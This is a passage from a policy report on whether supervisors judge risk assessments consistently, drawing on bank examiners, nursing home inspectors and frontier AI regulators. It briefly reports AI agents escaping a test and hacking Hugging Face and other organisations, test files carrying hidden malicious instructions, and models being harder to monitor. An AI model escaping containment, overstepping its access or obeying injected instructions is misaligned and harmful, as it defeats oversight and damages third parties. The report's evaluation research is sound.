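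Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss every one. They listed the positive and negative evidence on each, gathered more when they had too little, and explained all their ratings to the home's managers. Some of their consistency probably came from this procedure rather than from the wording of the standards. A regulator with detailed rules could require the same procedure, but only if inspectors had few enough rules to get through them all.

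### Why supervisors diverge

Discretion lets supervisors differ, but it doesn't explain why one group is regularly more lenient than another. Agarwal and colleagues made comparisons across states and years to find when state examiners differed most from federal ones.

Local incentives had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider. When house price growth was one standard deviation lower, the gap was about 20% wider. State officials may worry that a bad rating will force a local bank to close and that the area will lose jobs and loans, while federal agencies care more about the whole banking system. If so, state examiners are most lenient when banks are most likely to be in trouble.

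States with more experienced examiners gave ratings closer to the federal ones, but having more examiners per bank or a larger budget relative to the banks' assets made no clear difference. States that spent more of their budget on training also gave closer ratings, though that result was weak and disappeared in analyses that included other measures of staff quality.

Agarwal and colleagues found less evidence of corruption. State examiners weren't gentler where courts had convicted more officials of corruption. The researchers also used online CVs to count examiners who later took jobs in finance. If examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired, these moves should have been most common in the states with the gentlest examiners, but they were less common there. This could mean that banks hire the better examiners. However, examiners were much gentler in states with high public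 spending per person, which some economists associate with corrupt government, so corruption remains possible. The researchers named capture of supervisors by the banking industry as part of the explanation in their 2012 draft, but rejected it in 2013. The gap in the ratings is therefore much better established than its causes.

Banks' ability to choose a supervisor may also matter. More banks opened in or moved to states where the examiners were lenient compared with federal examiners. Lenient supervision could have attracted them, or states that wanted more banks could have become lenient. State departments charge fees that rise with a bank's size, and they were especially lenient with large banks. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the fees are only one possible explanation for that leniency.

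Supervisors can also disagree because they have seen different evidence, which accounted for about half of the disagreements in the Australian test. The other half came from different readings of the standards, and clearer wording would help only with those.

### What brings supervisors closer together

Having assessors discuss their ratings is the remedy with the most direct evidence, and one of the cheapest. After the Australian team and the nurse had rated a home separately, they discussed their ratings and could change them. Agreement on the homelike environment rose from 88% to 94%, and the correlation between their total scores rose from 0.93 to 0.96. Some of this could have been politeness, but the nurse, who had worked alone, admitted more often than the teams did that she had missed something important, so the discussions probably corrected real mistakes. Hearing the home's response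 to the ratings made little further difference.

A more expensive option is to have both supervisors examine every firm. Many state-chartered American banks were under both supervisors at once before the rotation began, and Agarwal and colleagues compared them with similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. After the supervisors started taking turns, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points relative to the others, and their reported share of bad loans fell by 0.15 percentage points. The federal examiners had probably kept the ratings strict when they took part every time, since less frequent federal examination is unlikely to have made the banks healthier. As with the original gap, this doesn't show that the stricter ratings were more accurate.

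Because state examiners were most lenient during local downturns, the researchers suggest rules that would automatically bring in a more distant supervisor during downturns and for large banks. This proposal follows from their results, but they didn't test it.

Europe has tried a central review on a much larger scale. In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks together with national authorities, began checking these banks' internal models. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB project report on TRIM* (2021) says the review was also meant to harmonise how supervisors treat the models. The ECB (2021) reports that it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, made more than 5,000 findings, and gave the banks binding deadlines to correct the problems.

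The corrections raised risk-weighted assets under the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion, according to the ECB. At the basic 8% requirement, that means €22 billion more capital. One cause was that banks had underestimated their losses when borrowers defaulted, according to Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021). GlobalCapital's *ECB: TRIM will shave 70bp from bank capital ratios* put the expected fall in banks' main capital ratio at 0.71 percentage points.

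The review suggests that supervisors had let through many errors when they approved these models earlier. It is less clear how much the review made supervisors or banks more consistent. The ECB says it reduced differences that didn't reflect risk, but neither the number of findings nor the €275 billion measures that reduction. For example, adding 12% to two banks' average risk weights of 40% and 60% gives 44.8% and 67.2%, which are slightly further apart. The European Banking Authority's mixed figures on convergence since 2015 don't settle the question either, because they also cover other banks and partly reflect real differences in risk. A direct test of supervisors' consistency would be to have two inspection teams from different countries assess the same bank's model separately, as the nurse and the government team did in the Australian homes.

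## Whether oversight of frontier AI would diverge in the same way

Nobody has yet asked two AI supervisors to judge the same developer's risk assessment separately, and most of them have only just started work. The closest evidence comes from government institutes that have tested the same AI models, sometimes with different results. Beyond that, any prediction depends on whether the causes of disagreement among bank examiners and among nursing home inspectors also apply to AI oversight.

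### The bodies that will judge assessments

| Body | Task | Access to evidence | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Can demand documents and test the model itself | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; can restrict a model's sale |
| EU Scientific Panel | Advises the AI Office and warns it of risks | Can request information if a third of its members agree | None |
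| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Enforce SB 53 and receive incident reports | Public frameworks, incident reports, summaries of some risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Public frameworks and incident reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
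| Illinois auditors | Audit developers every year from 2028 | The developer's records | None of their own |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and advises the government | By agreement with the developer | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models and develops measurement methods | By agreement with the developer | None |

The AI Office has the strongest powers. If a developer provides insufficient information, the office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq explains. A fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

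These bodies also have different tasks, as California mainly checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while the AI Office has to decide whether the assessment is good enough. If a developer promises to test every model for 12 weeks but stops after 10 because the results are already clear, California could call this a violation, while the AI Office might find the 10 weeks sufficient. That difference would come from the laws, even if each supervisor applied its own law perfectly.

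The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The European Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The Scientific Panel adds 60 independent experts, most of whom work in academia. The European Commission's list of members includes Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the papers on rules and risk thresholds with Schuett and Koessler, and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who helped adapt nuclear risk assessment to AI. The AI Office can therefore get advice from people who know the available methods well.

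The Panel could also disagree with the AI Office. It can issue a "qualified alert" about a model by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. If the Office decided that an alert needed no action, the two bodies would have judged the same model differently.

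### The first months of European enforcement

Before August 2026, the AI Office could see only what developers chose to show it. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without reaching the stage of discussing access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Anthropic did offer its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

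The first serious incidents happened before the AI Office had enforcement powers. In July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

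The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq gives it as 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models and may have seen the requests itself. The two dates could also refer to different batches of requests.

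Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

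OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Constantin had not verified this independently. Constantin also reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. California's law explicitly covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so the same escape could fall under California's authority but outside the AI Office's.

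On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI incidents. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing, and that her staff were still analysing the answers to the first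 requests.

By early December 2026, the AI Office had announced no decision on whether any developer's risk assessment was adequate, so there are no public decisions to compare. The Act's newest prohibition, in force since 2 December, covers AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will enforce it together. Enforcement may show how well they coordinate, but the prohibition has little to do with catastrophic risk.

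Such a record could take years to build. The Commission has supervised large online platforms under the Digital Services Act since April 2023. Since then it has opened over a dozen proceedings, made 20 preliminary findings of a violation and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission explains this pace by saying that its decisions have to survive in court.

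### Two institutes, the same three models

The best direct evidence comes from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which tested the same three AI models on 12 routine tasks. The tasks included writing welcome emails to new employees and sending a customer's order to delivery partners (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The files contained passwords, health details and other information that the models should not share.

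The institutes agreed on the tasks, the criteria for success and the AI model that would grade the results. Each then built its own testing software and ran every task ten times with every model. The table shows how often a model completed the whole task correctly and met every safety criterion.

| Tasks and model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six tasks, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
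| Singapore's six tasks, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six tasks, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six tasks, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's six tasks, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's six tasks, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six results differ by less than five percentage points, but Model B's results on Singapore's tasks differ by 23. If the runs are independent, chance would produce a gap that large in about 1% of single comparisons, and at least once in about 6% of sets of six. Differences between the two setups probably caused at least part of the gap.

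That gap came almost entirely from whether Model B completed the task correctly. It met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of South Korea's, but completed the task correctly in only 35 and 21 of those, respectively. Across all six comparisons, the share of fully safe runs never differed by more than 7.5 percentage points. A supervisor interested only in data leaks would have got similar results from either institute.

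Even a small difference can change the verdict when a score is near the threshold, though. If a model had to be fully safe in at least half of the runs on Singapore's tasks, Model C would pass in Singapore, with 55%, and fail in South Korea, with 47.5%.

Some of the smaller differences came from how the institutes counted unfinished runs. On the South Korean tasks, 17 of Singapore's runs hit a length limit, and Singapore left them out of its percentages. Counting them as failures would change Singapore's last three results to 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%. Each would then differ from South Korea's result by at most one run out of 60.

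The setups also differed in how the simulated user and the AI model interacted. In Singapore's software, the user talked to the model directly, while in South Korea's the model had to call the user as a tool. South Korea connected some tasks to live services, such as a real Slack workspace, while Singapore used imitations. Baek and colleagues conclude that reproducing results with independently built software is difficult even when the tasks are the same.

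The study probably understates how much two supervisors could disagree, because they might also choose different tasks, criteria and graders. It measured only how the models behaved, so a supervisor would still have to judge what probability of serious harm that behaviour implies.

### What changed in the joint testing exercises

Both institutes belong to an international network of government AI institutes. UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, including the EU, the UK and the United States. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and no later exercise had appeared by November 2026.

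The aim was more to improve testing methods than to compare institutes. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise is more useful here because the participants varied several parts of the test.

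Half of the third exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked the AI model to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led to a file with hidden malicious instructions. Singapore ran the tests on a large model and a smaller one. People at the institutes and two other AI models then graded the results.

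| What varied | Effect |
|---|---|
| Language | The large model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, the small one 14% to 35% |
| Human or AI grader | One AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, the other on 23% to 41% |
| Temperature, a setting for how random the model's answers are | No significant difference in the model tested |

Each institute graded its own languages, and translation errors caused some of the tools to fail, so the differences in the first row shouldn't all be attributed to language. The 24-point range for the large model could include differences between graders, which are what a study of supervisors would need to measure, but the exercise can't separate these from the effects of language. It also used only one run for each combination of model and language.

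The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, although in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter. When an AI model began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for having started, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished. A supervisor that relied on AI graders would probably approve more models than one that used people.

People also disagreed with one another about whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website, or to send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's name. Some gave a verdict on nearly every task, while others more often marked difficult ones as impossible to judge. Australian nursing home inspectors disagreed for similar reasons, and in both cases discussion resolved some of the differences.

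The instructions to the AI graders also needed revision. The first version listed only ways to fail, which sometimes led the graders to flag a successful result as a failure. France designed an alternative that no longer asked the grader to identify the type of task, since the organisers already knew it. Two supervisors using the same tasks and grading model could still get different results if they worded these instructions differently.

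Working together should gradually make the institutes' methods more alike. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the same exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In July 2026 the network published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives shared guidance on setting objectives and choosing tests. But the network's members have national interests. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), writes that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

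### One estimate, three readings

Even with identical test results, supervisors can disagree about how to read the final estimate. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly probability that its model contributes to a catastrophe. Because it is unsure of the answer, it reports a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values. The median is 0.2% and the 95th percentile is 2%. The spread of the curve, $\sigma$, follows from the ratio of these two figures, and the mean follows from the spread:

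$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(2/0.2)}{1.645} \approx 1.40$$

$$\text{mean} = 0.2\% \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 0.53\%$$

The law sets a limit of 1% a year but doesn't specify which figure must stay below it.

| Figure the supervisor reads | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2% | Accept |
| Mean | 0.53% | Accept |
| 95th percentile | 2% | Reject |

All three readings are defensible. The median is the developer's middle estimate, and a few extreme guesses hardly change it. The mean is the probability of a catastrophe next year after accounting for the uncertainty, so a supervisor needs it to calculate expected harm. The 95th percentile gives the public some protection if the developer's middle estimate is too low. By the developer's own account, there is about a one in eight chance that the true probability is above the limit.

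The choice of statistic can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second developer has studied its model more closely and reports a median of 0.6% and a 95th percentile of 0.9%. Its mean is about 0.62%. A supervisor who uses the median or the mean will consider the first model safer, but one who uses the 95th percentile will consider the second safer and reject only the first.

The first developer could satisfy all three supervisors by claiming to be more certain. Its 90% range currently runs from 0.02% to 2%. If it narrowed the range to between 0.04% and just under 1%, the median would stay at 0.2% and the 95th percentile would meet the limit. A supervisor would have trouble proving that the experts' confidence was unjustified.

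### Which causes of divergence carry over

AI supervisors have at least as much discretion as bank supervisors. Bank examiners differed less over capital than over management, and a frontier AI assessment contains very little like a capital ratio. The supervisor has to decide whether the risk model is state-of-the-art, whether the scenarios are complete and whether the safety margin is appropriate, without settled methods or a set level of acceptable risk.

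Differences in evidence should matter less than they do for nursing homes or banks, because different authorities can assess the same AI model, and much of the developer's documentation will also be the same. So far, though, the authorities have unequal access. The AI Office can demand internal files, the British institute needs the developer's agreement, and California receives summaries of some assessments.

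Even the AI Office depends heavily on what developers report about themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. If one authority could verify these claims and another had to take them on trust, they could reach different verdicts even if they interpreted the rules the same way.

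The EU enforces its rules for general-purpose AI models centrally through the AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains. Supervision of these models therefore starts without one major cause of divergence, the differing national practices that the European Central Bank had to review in banking.

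A single office can still treat developers differently, since one official may look at the mean of a risk estimate and another at the 95th percentile. But there are so few frontier developers that the staff could discuss every important case together, as the Australian inspectors discussed every standard.

Having few developers also makes inconsistency harder to detect. If two AI supervisors differed as much as federal and state bank examiners did, relative to the usual variation in their ratings, each would have to make about 140 assessments before the gap could be detected by the usual statistical standards. At ten models a year, that would take 14 years. It would take less time if both supervisors assessed the same models, but a developer that suspects unfair treatment will probably have only a few other cases to compare with its own.

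Bank examiners differed more where expertise was scarce, and scarcity also gives each official more influence. The AI Office's 38 safety staff cover biology, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so one person's view may decide how the Office judges risks in one of these fields. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited resources on the few providers with the most capable models. That should make oversight of those providers more consistent, but the others could get a less thorough review.

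Developers have less freedom than banks to choose a lenient supervisor. A developer that sells in both Europe and California has to follow both sets of rules wherever it is based, though it could still delay releasing a model in the EU or not release it there. In Illinois, an auditor could win business by being lenient if developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits.

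Commercial and political pressure is the most likely cause of divergence between supervisors. Like the state bank examiners who were gentler in local downturns, California's officials have local interests to consider, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. The EU mostly regulates other countries' companies, so it has less to lose at home from a strict decision but may face retaliation from abroad. Soares reports that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price".

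Civil society groups are pressing in the other direction and have asked the Commission to use its full powers. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the rules are enforced for years. Without a numerical limit, officials will find it harder to show that their decisions don't depend on who complains the loudest.

Divergence between jurisdictions seems more likely than divergence within the EU. Nuclear regulators still set different limits despite a mature method and decades of cooperation, and AI authorities have neither the method nor the history. The summer's incidents may provide the first real comparison, because several American states are also investigating, according to Virkkunen in ECO. But each authority will apply its own law to its own evidence, so different outcomes won't necessarily mean that the supervisors were inconsistent.

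Divergence could also have more serious consequences in AI than in nuclear power. A lenient nuclear regulator mainly puts its own population and close neighbours at risk. If the AI Office kept a dangerous model off the European market and another country allowed its release, criminals there could still use it to attack a European hospital.

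## Writing a mixed standard and checking that it is applied evenly

A regulator can limit this kind of divergence without waiting for an agreed method. It can set the parts of a standard that don't depend on developers' expertise, let developers decide the rest, and test regularly whether firms and supervisors reach similar answers. No AI law yet does all of this, but recent proposals and two new California laws cover parts of it.

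### Who proposes what

Touzet and colleagues describe "one coherent option" for dividing the work, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with preset tolerance levels before certifying a model for release. Touzet and colleagues leave the tolerance levels to policymakers. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found a similar division of work in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation.

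*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for binding federal minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. The standards would apply to companies that have trained a model with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms could eventually help with the first check, but only the government could do the second.

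ARI would have developers express their thresholds as model behaviour or test results, so a company could comply without estimating a probability of harm. The two proposals are still compatible, because a federal minimum standard could require every framework to include a risk estimate, and ARI's examiners could then enforce that requirement.

California has regulated the auditors rather than the assessments. SB 813, signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls the framework voluntary, and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct audits of compliance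 with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

SB 813 lost much of its content before it became law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the original version would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. A June 2026 version would have created a commission to write safety standards, including criteria for whether a model's risk was appropriate given the severity and likelihood of harm. The final law has no commission, and verifiers propose their own metrics and methods.

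Standards bodies have so far written more about process than about numbers. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should manage AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000's general guidance to AI risks. Neither sets an acceptable probability of harm. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to support the AI Act, but mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring. Touzet and colleagues point out that international bodies often specify how companies model risk in aviation, banking and nuclear power. These bodies could eventually do the same for AI, perhaps starting with a common template or a set of reference cases.

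### Objections to deciding by numbers

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilities as evidence for certification. Touzet and colleagues explain that engineers must show by observation, measurement or test that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. Nobody can verify a probabilistic risk assessment in these ways. By this standard, a developer's claim of a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe would be no reason to approve a model.

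All five industries that Touzet and colleagues reviewed have some fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the failure is. An aircraft, for example, must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the worst AI harms but acknowledge that nobody can provide them for current models. A regulator could still require every model to pass a few tests regardless of its estimated risk. One test might give a hired team 200 hours to try to get past the safeguards and obtain instructions for making a weapon. Failing would be enough to stop a release, although passing wouldn't prove that the model is safe.

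Another objection is that it is too early to set binding standards. In 2024 Anthropic supported outside testing but said it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", and proposed trying out a system first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block releases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes both positions and records that several technology trade associations opposed the bill.

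Anthropic's earlier argument is still a good one when applied to numerical risk thresholds, which nobody has tried on frontier AI. It supports starting with a trial year in which developers submit estimates but no release depends on them. The June version of SB 813 allowed voluntary pilots of new standards, but the final law doesn't mention pilots.

### Eight steps

The table lists the steps in the order a drafter would take them, with the main alternative to each.

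| Step | Main alternative | Cost of the alternative | Sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the harms and the metric | Each developer defines its own | Nobody can compare the estimates or add them up | Serious incidents keep falling outside the definition |
| 2. Fix how developers report uncertainty | Ask for a single figure | The supervisor can't see how unsure the developer is | Ranges get narrower without new evidence |
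| 3. Free method, common template | Prescribe one method | Every developer has the same blind spots | Reviewers can't reproduce the estimate from the template |
| 4. Give everyone the same reference cases | Compare estimates for real models | The models differ, so the cause of a gap is unclear | Answers converge on old cases but not on new ones |
| 5. Add a default method and a floor | Send weak assessments back | Delay, with no usable estimate in the meantime | Most estimates are exactly at the floor |
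| 6. Bring in independent reviewers | Government staff review everything | Too few staff as the work grows | Reviewers almost never disagree with developers |
| 7. Compare supervisors' decisions | A central office checks finished decisions | The office already knows the first verdict | Supervisors agree but miss errors planted in the file |
| 8. Set dates and triggers for changes | Review on fixed dates only | The standard can be out of date for months | Triggers occur and nothing changes |

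### Steps 1 and 2: what to estimate and how to report it

For each harm, the drafter should write one sentence defining what developers should estimate. For cyberattacks, that sentence could be "the increase, due to this AI model, in the probability that a single attack causes more than $1 billion in damage within 12 months of its first use". A second sentence should fix the baseline, such as the tools available to attackers on 1 January 2027. "First use" should include use inside the company, as ARI proposes, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

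ARI's list of risks covers weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI acting outside human control, and the automation of AI research. The law would set this list, and the regulator could add to it but not remove anything. Automated research doesn't fit the sentence above, because it mainly speeds up the other risks. Instead of a risk estimate for automated research, a regulator could collect the figures that ARI wants developers to report every quarter, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research.

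The standard should also require every developer to report the same statistics, such as the median, mean, and 5th and 95th percentiles, and specify which one the supervisor compares with the limit. The mean is probably the best choice, because a limit on the 95th percentile would give developers a strong reason to hide their doubts. A high 95th percentile could still trigger a closer review.

Developers can also lower the mean by claiming to be more certain, so the supervisor needs a way to check their confidence. It could ask the developer's experts 50 questions whose answers are known. Their 90% ranges should contain the right answer about 45 times. If they contain it only 30 times, the ranges are too narrow, and the supervisor should ask for wider ones in the risk estimate.

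### Step 3: a template for assumptions

The template should include every assumption behind the estimate, the evidence for it, and the developer's confidence in it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted such records mainly so analysts could tell which assumptions new information had overturned. An entry might record that ten criminal groups could attempt the attack, that this number comes from police reports, that confidence in it is low, and that doubling it would double the estimate.

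The template also has to cover how the assumptions depend on one another. A risk model with $n$ factors has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five factors make 10 pairs and ten factors make 45. Most current risk models assume that all the factors are independent. Justifying every pair would take too long, but the template could require an explanation wherever a plausible dependency would at least double the result.

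To test the template, the regulator can give a completed one to an analyst who has never spoken to the developer. If the analyst can't get within, say, 10% of the developer's figure, something important is missing. Some of the contents would help attackers, so the workshop's participants favoured sharing general findings widely and sharing the detailed scenarios and values only with trusted technical bodies.

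### Step 4: four answers to one reference case

Suppose a regulator describes a hypothetical AI model, including its test results, its safeguards and who can use it. The regulator asks four developers to estimate the yearly probability that the model leads to a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. Nobody could carry out this attack without AI, so the total risk and the added risk are the same. The regulator's default method gives 2%.

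| Developer | Own estimate | With a floor of 1.45% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1.45% |
| B | 1% | 1.45% |
| C | 2% | 2% |
| D | 8% | 8% |

The highest estimate is 16 times the lowest. The templates from A and D show where the gap comes from:

| | A | D | D divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 4% | 4 |
| Share of successes that cost over $1 billion | 1% | 2% | 2 |
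| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.005 | 0.08 | 16 |

For numbers this small, the expected number of catastrophes is close to the probability of having at least one. If the regulator repeats the exercise but gives everyone the same number of attempts and the same share of very costly successes, the gap between A and D falls from sixteenfold to fourfold. The regulator could therefore remove much of the disagreement by publishing those two figures, without prescribing a method. The remaining disagreement is about how often attacks succeed, so reviewers should focus on that.

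If the regulator uses the same case every year, developers will learn what answer it expects. It should therefore keep one old case to measure change and add a new one that nobody has seen. At least one case should be about a common crime, so that the regulator can compare the answers with real records.

### Step 5: what a floor can and can't do

A default method gives the supervisor something to use when a developer's own assessment is too weak. A floor limits how far below the default any developer's estimate can go. The floor in the example is 1.45%, which is 72.5% of the default, the same percentage that bank regulators chose for their floor. It almost triples A's figure, raises B's by 45%, and reduces the spread from sixteenfold to about five-and-a-half-fold.

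The limit determines whether this changes any decisions. If developers may release a model with an estimated risk of up to 1%, A and B would pass on their own figures but fail once the floor is applied. If the limit is 1.5%, both pass with or without the floor.

A floor this high also comes close to prescribing the default method. With a limit of 1%, a model can pass only if the default method gives 1.38% or less, however good the developer's own method is. When reasonable estimates differ by a factor of ten, letting developers choose a method achieves little if their choice can lower the result by only 27.5%. A floor at 25% of the default result would be 0.5%, which would leave A's estimate unchanged but still stop anyone from reporting 0.01%. The regulator could base the percentage on how much independent teams disagree when they all use the default method.

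The floor can't correct an error in the default. Suppose D is right and the true probability is 8%. A and B would still report less than a fifth of the risk, and C and the default would agree but both be wrong. If A is right instead, the floor makes A report nearly three times the true risk and blocks a model that is within the 1% limit. The regulator can't tell from the four answers which case is true.

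D could also switch to the default and report 2% instead of 8% without making its model any safer. To close this loophole, a developer that changes methods should have to report both results for a couple of years. When a supervisor replaces a weak assessment, it should use the higher of the default figure and the developer's own.

### Step 6: what reviewers should ask, and who pays them

Reviewers should question A and D equally hard, since either could be right. They could ask A:

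- Which routes to a catastrophe did you leave out?
- Does your 1% success rate treat the steps of the attack as independent, and what if they aren't?
- How much did you reduce the estimate for safeguards, and has anyone outside the company tried to get past them?
- Do you use the same figure elsewhere, for example when you buy insurance?

And D:

- Is 8% your mean, or did you report a more cautious percentile?
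- Have you counted the same attack under two scenarios?
- Do you have test results or incident reports that the other developers haven't seen?

Each company should then recalculate its estimate with the other's assumptions, one at a time. If A adopts D's success rate, its estimate rises from 0.5% to 2%. C also needs some scrutiny because it may have copied its inputs from the default method. If it did, its agreement with the default means very little.

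These questions are useful only if the reviewers don't depend on the developer's goodwill. SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under ARI's stricter proposal, developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. AB 1405 forbids auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards.

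The cost of computing can also make reviewers dependent on the companies they review. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used was from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Few non-profits could have done the same work without the company's help, though this doesn't show that METR was lenient. A public fund could pay for this access too.

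The verifiers' freedom under SB 813 is also a problem, because they could disagree with one another as much as the four developers do. The law lets the agency decide what applicants must submit, so the agency could give every applicant the same reference case before designating any. Disagreement would also be easier to see if verifiers published their conclusions. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, an evaluator would read the developer's full risk report, test its most capable models and publish whether it disagreed with the developer's overall assessment of the risk.

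### Step 7: two supervisors, one file

ARI's plan would produce some of the data needed to compare supervisors. At first, the government would examine every developer itself. Once there were enough accredited verifiers, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer for every type of risk. Eventually, a verifier chosen by the government could replace the government's own team, though the government would always carry out some examinations. A "marked difference" between two examinations would trigger a review. ARI doesn't define "marked", so a drafter would have to, perhaps as opposite verdicts or estimates more than three times apart.

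As with the nursing home inspectors, the comparison has to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two teams separately judge the same 20 files, each approves 16, and they agree on 16. That is 80% agreement, but two teams that each approved 80% of files at random would agree on 68%. A standard correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, gives

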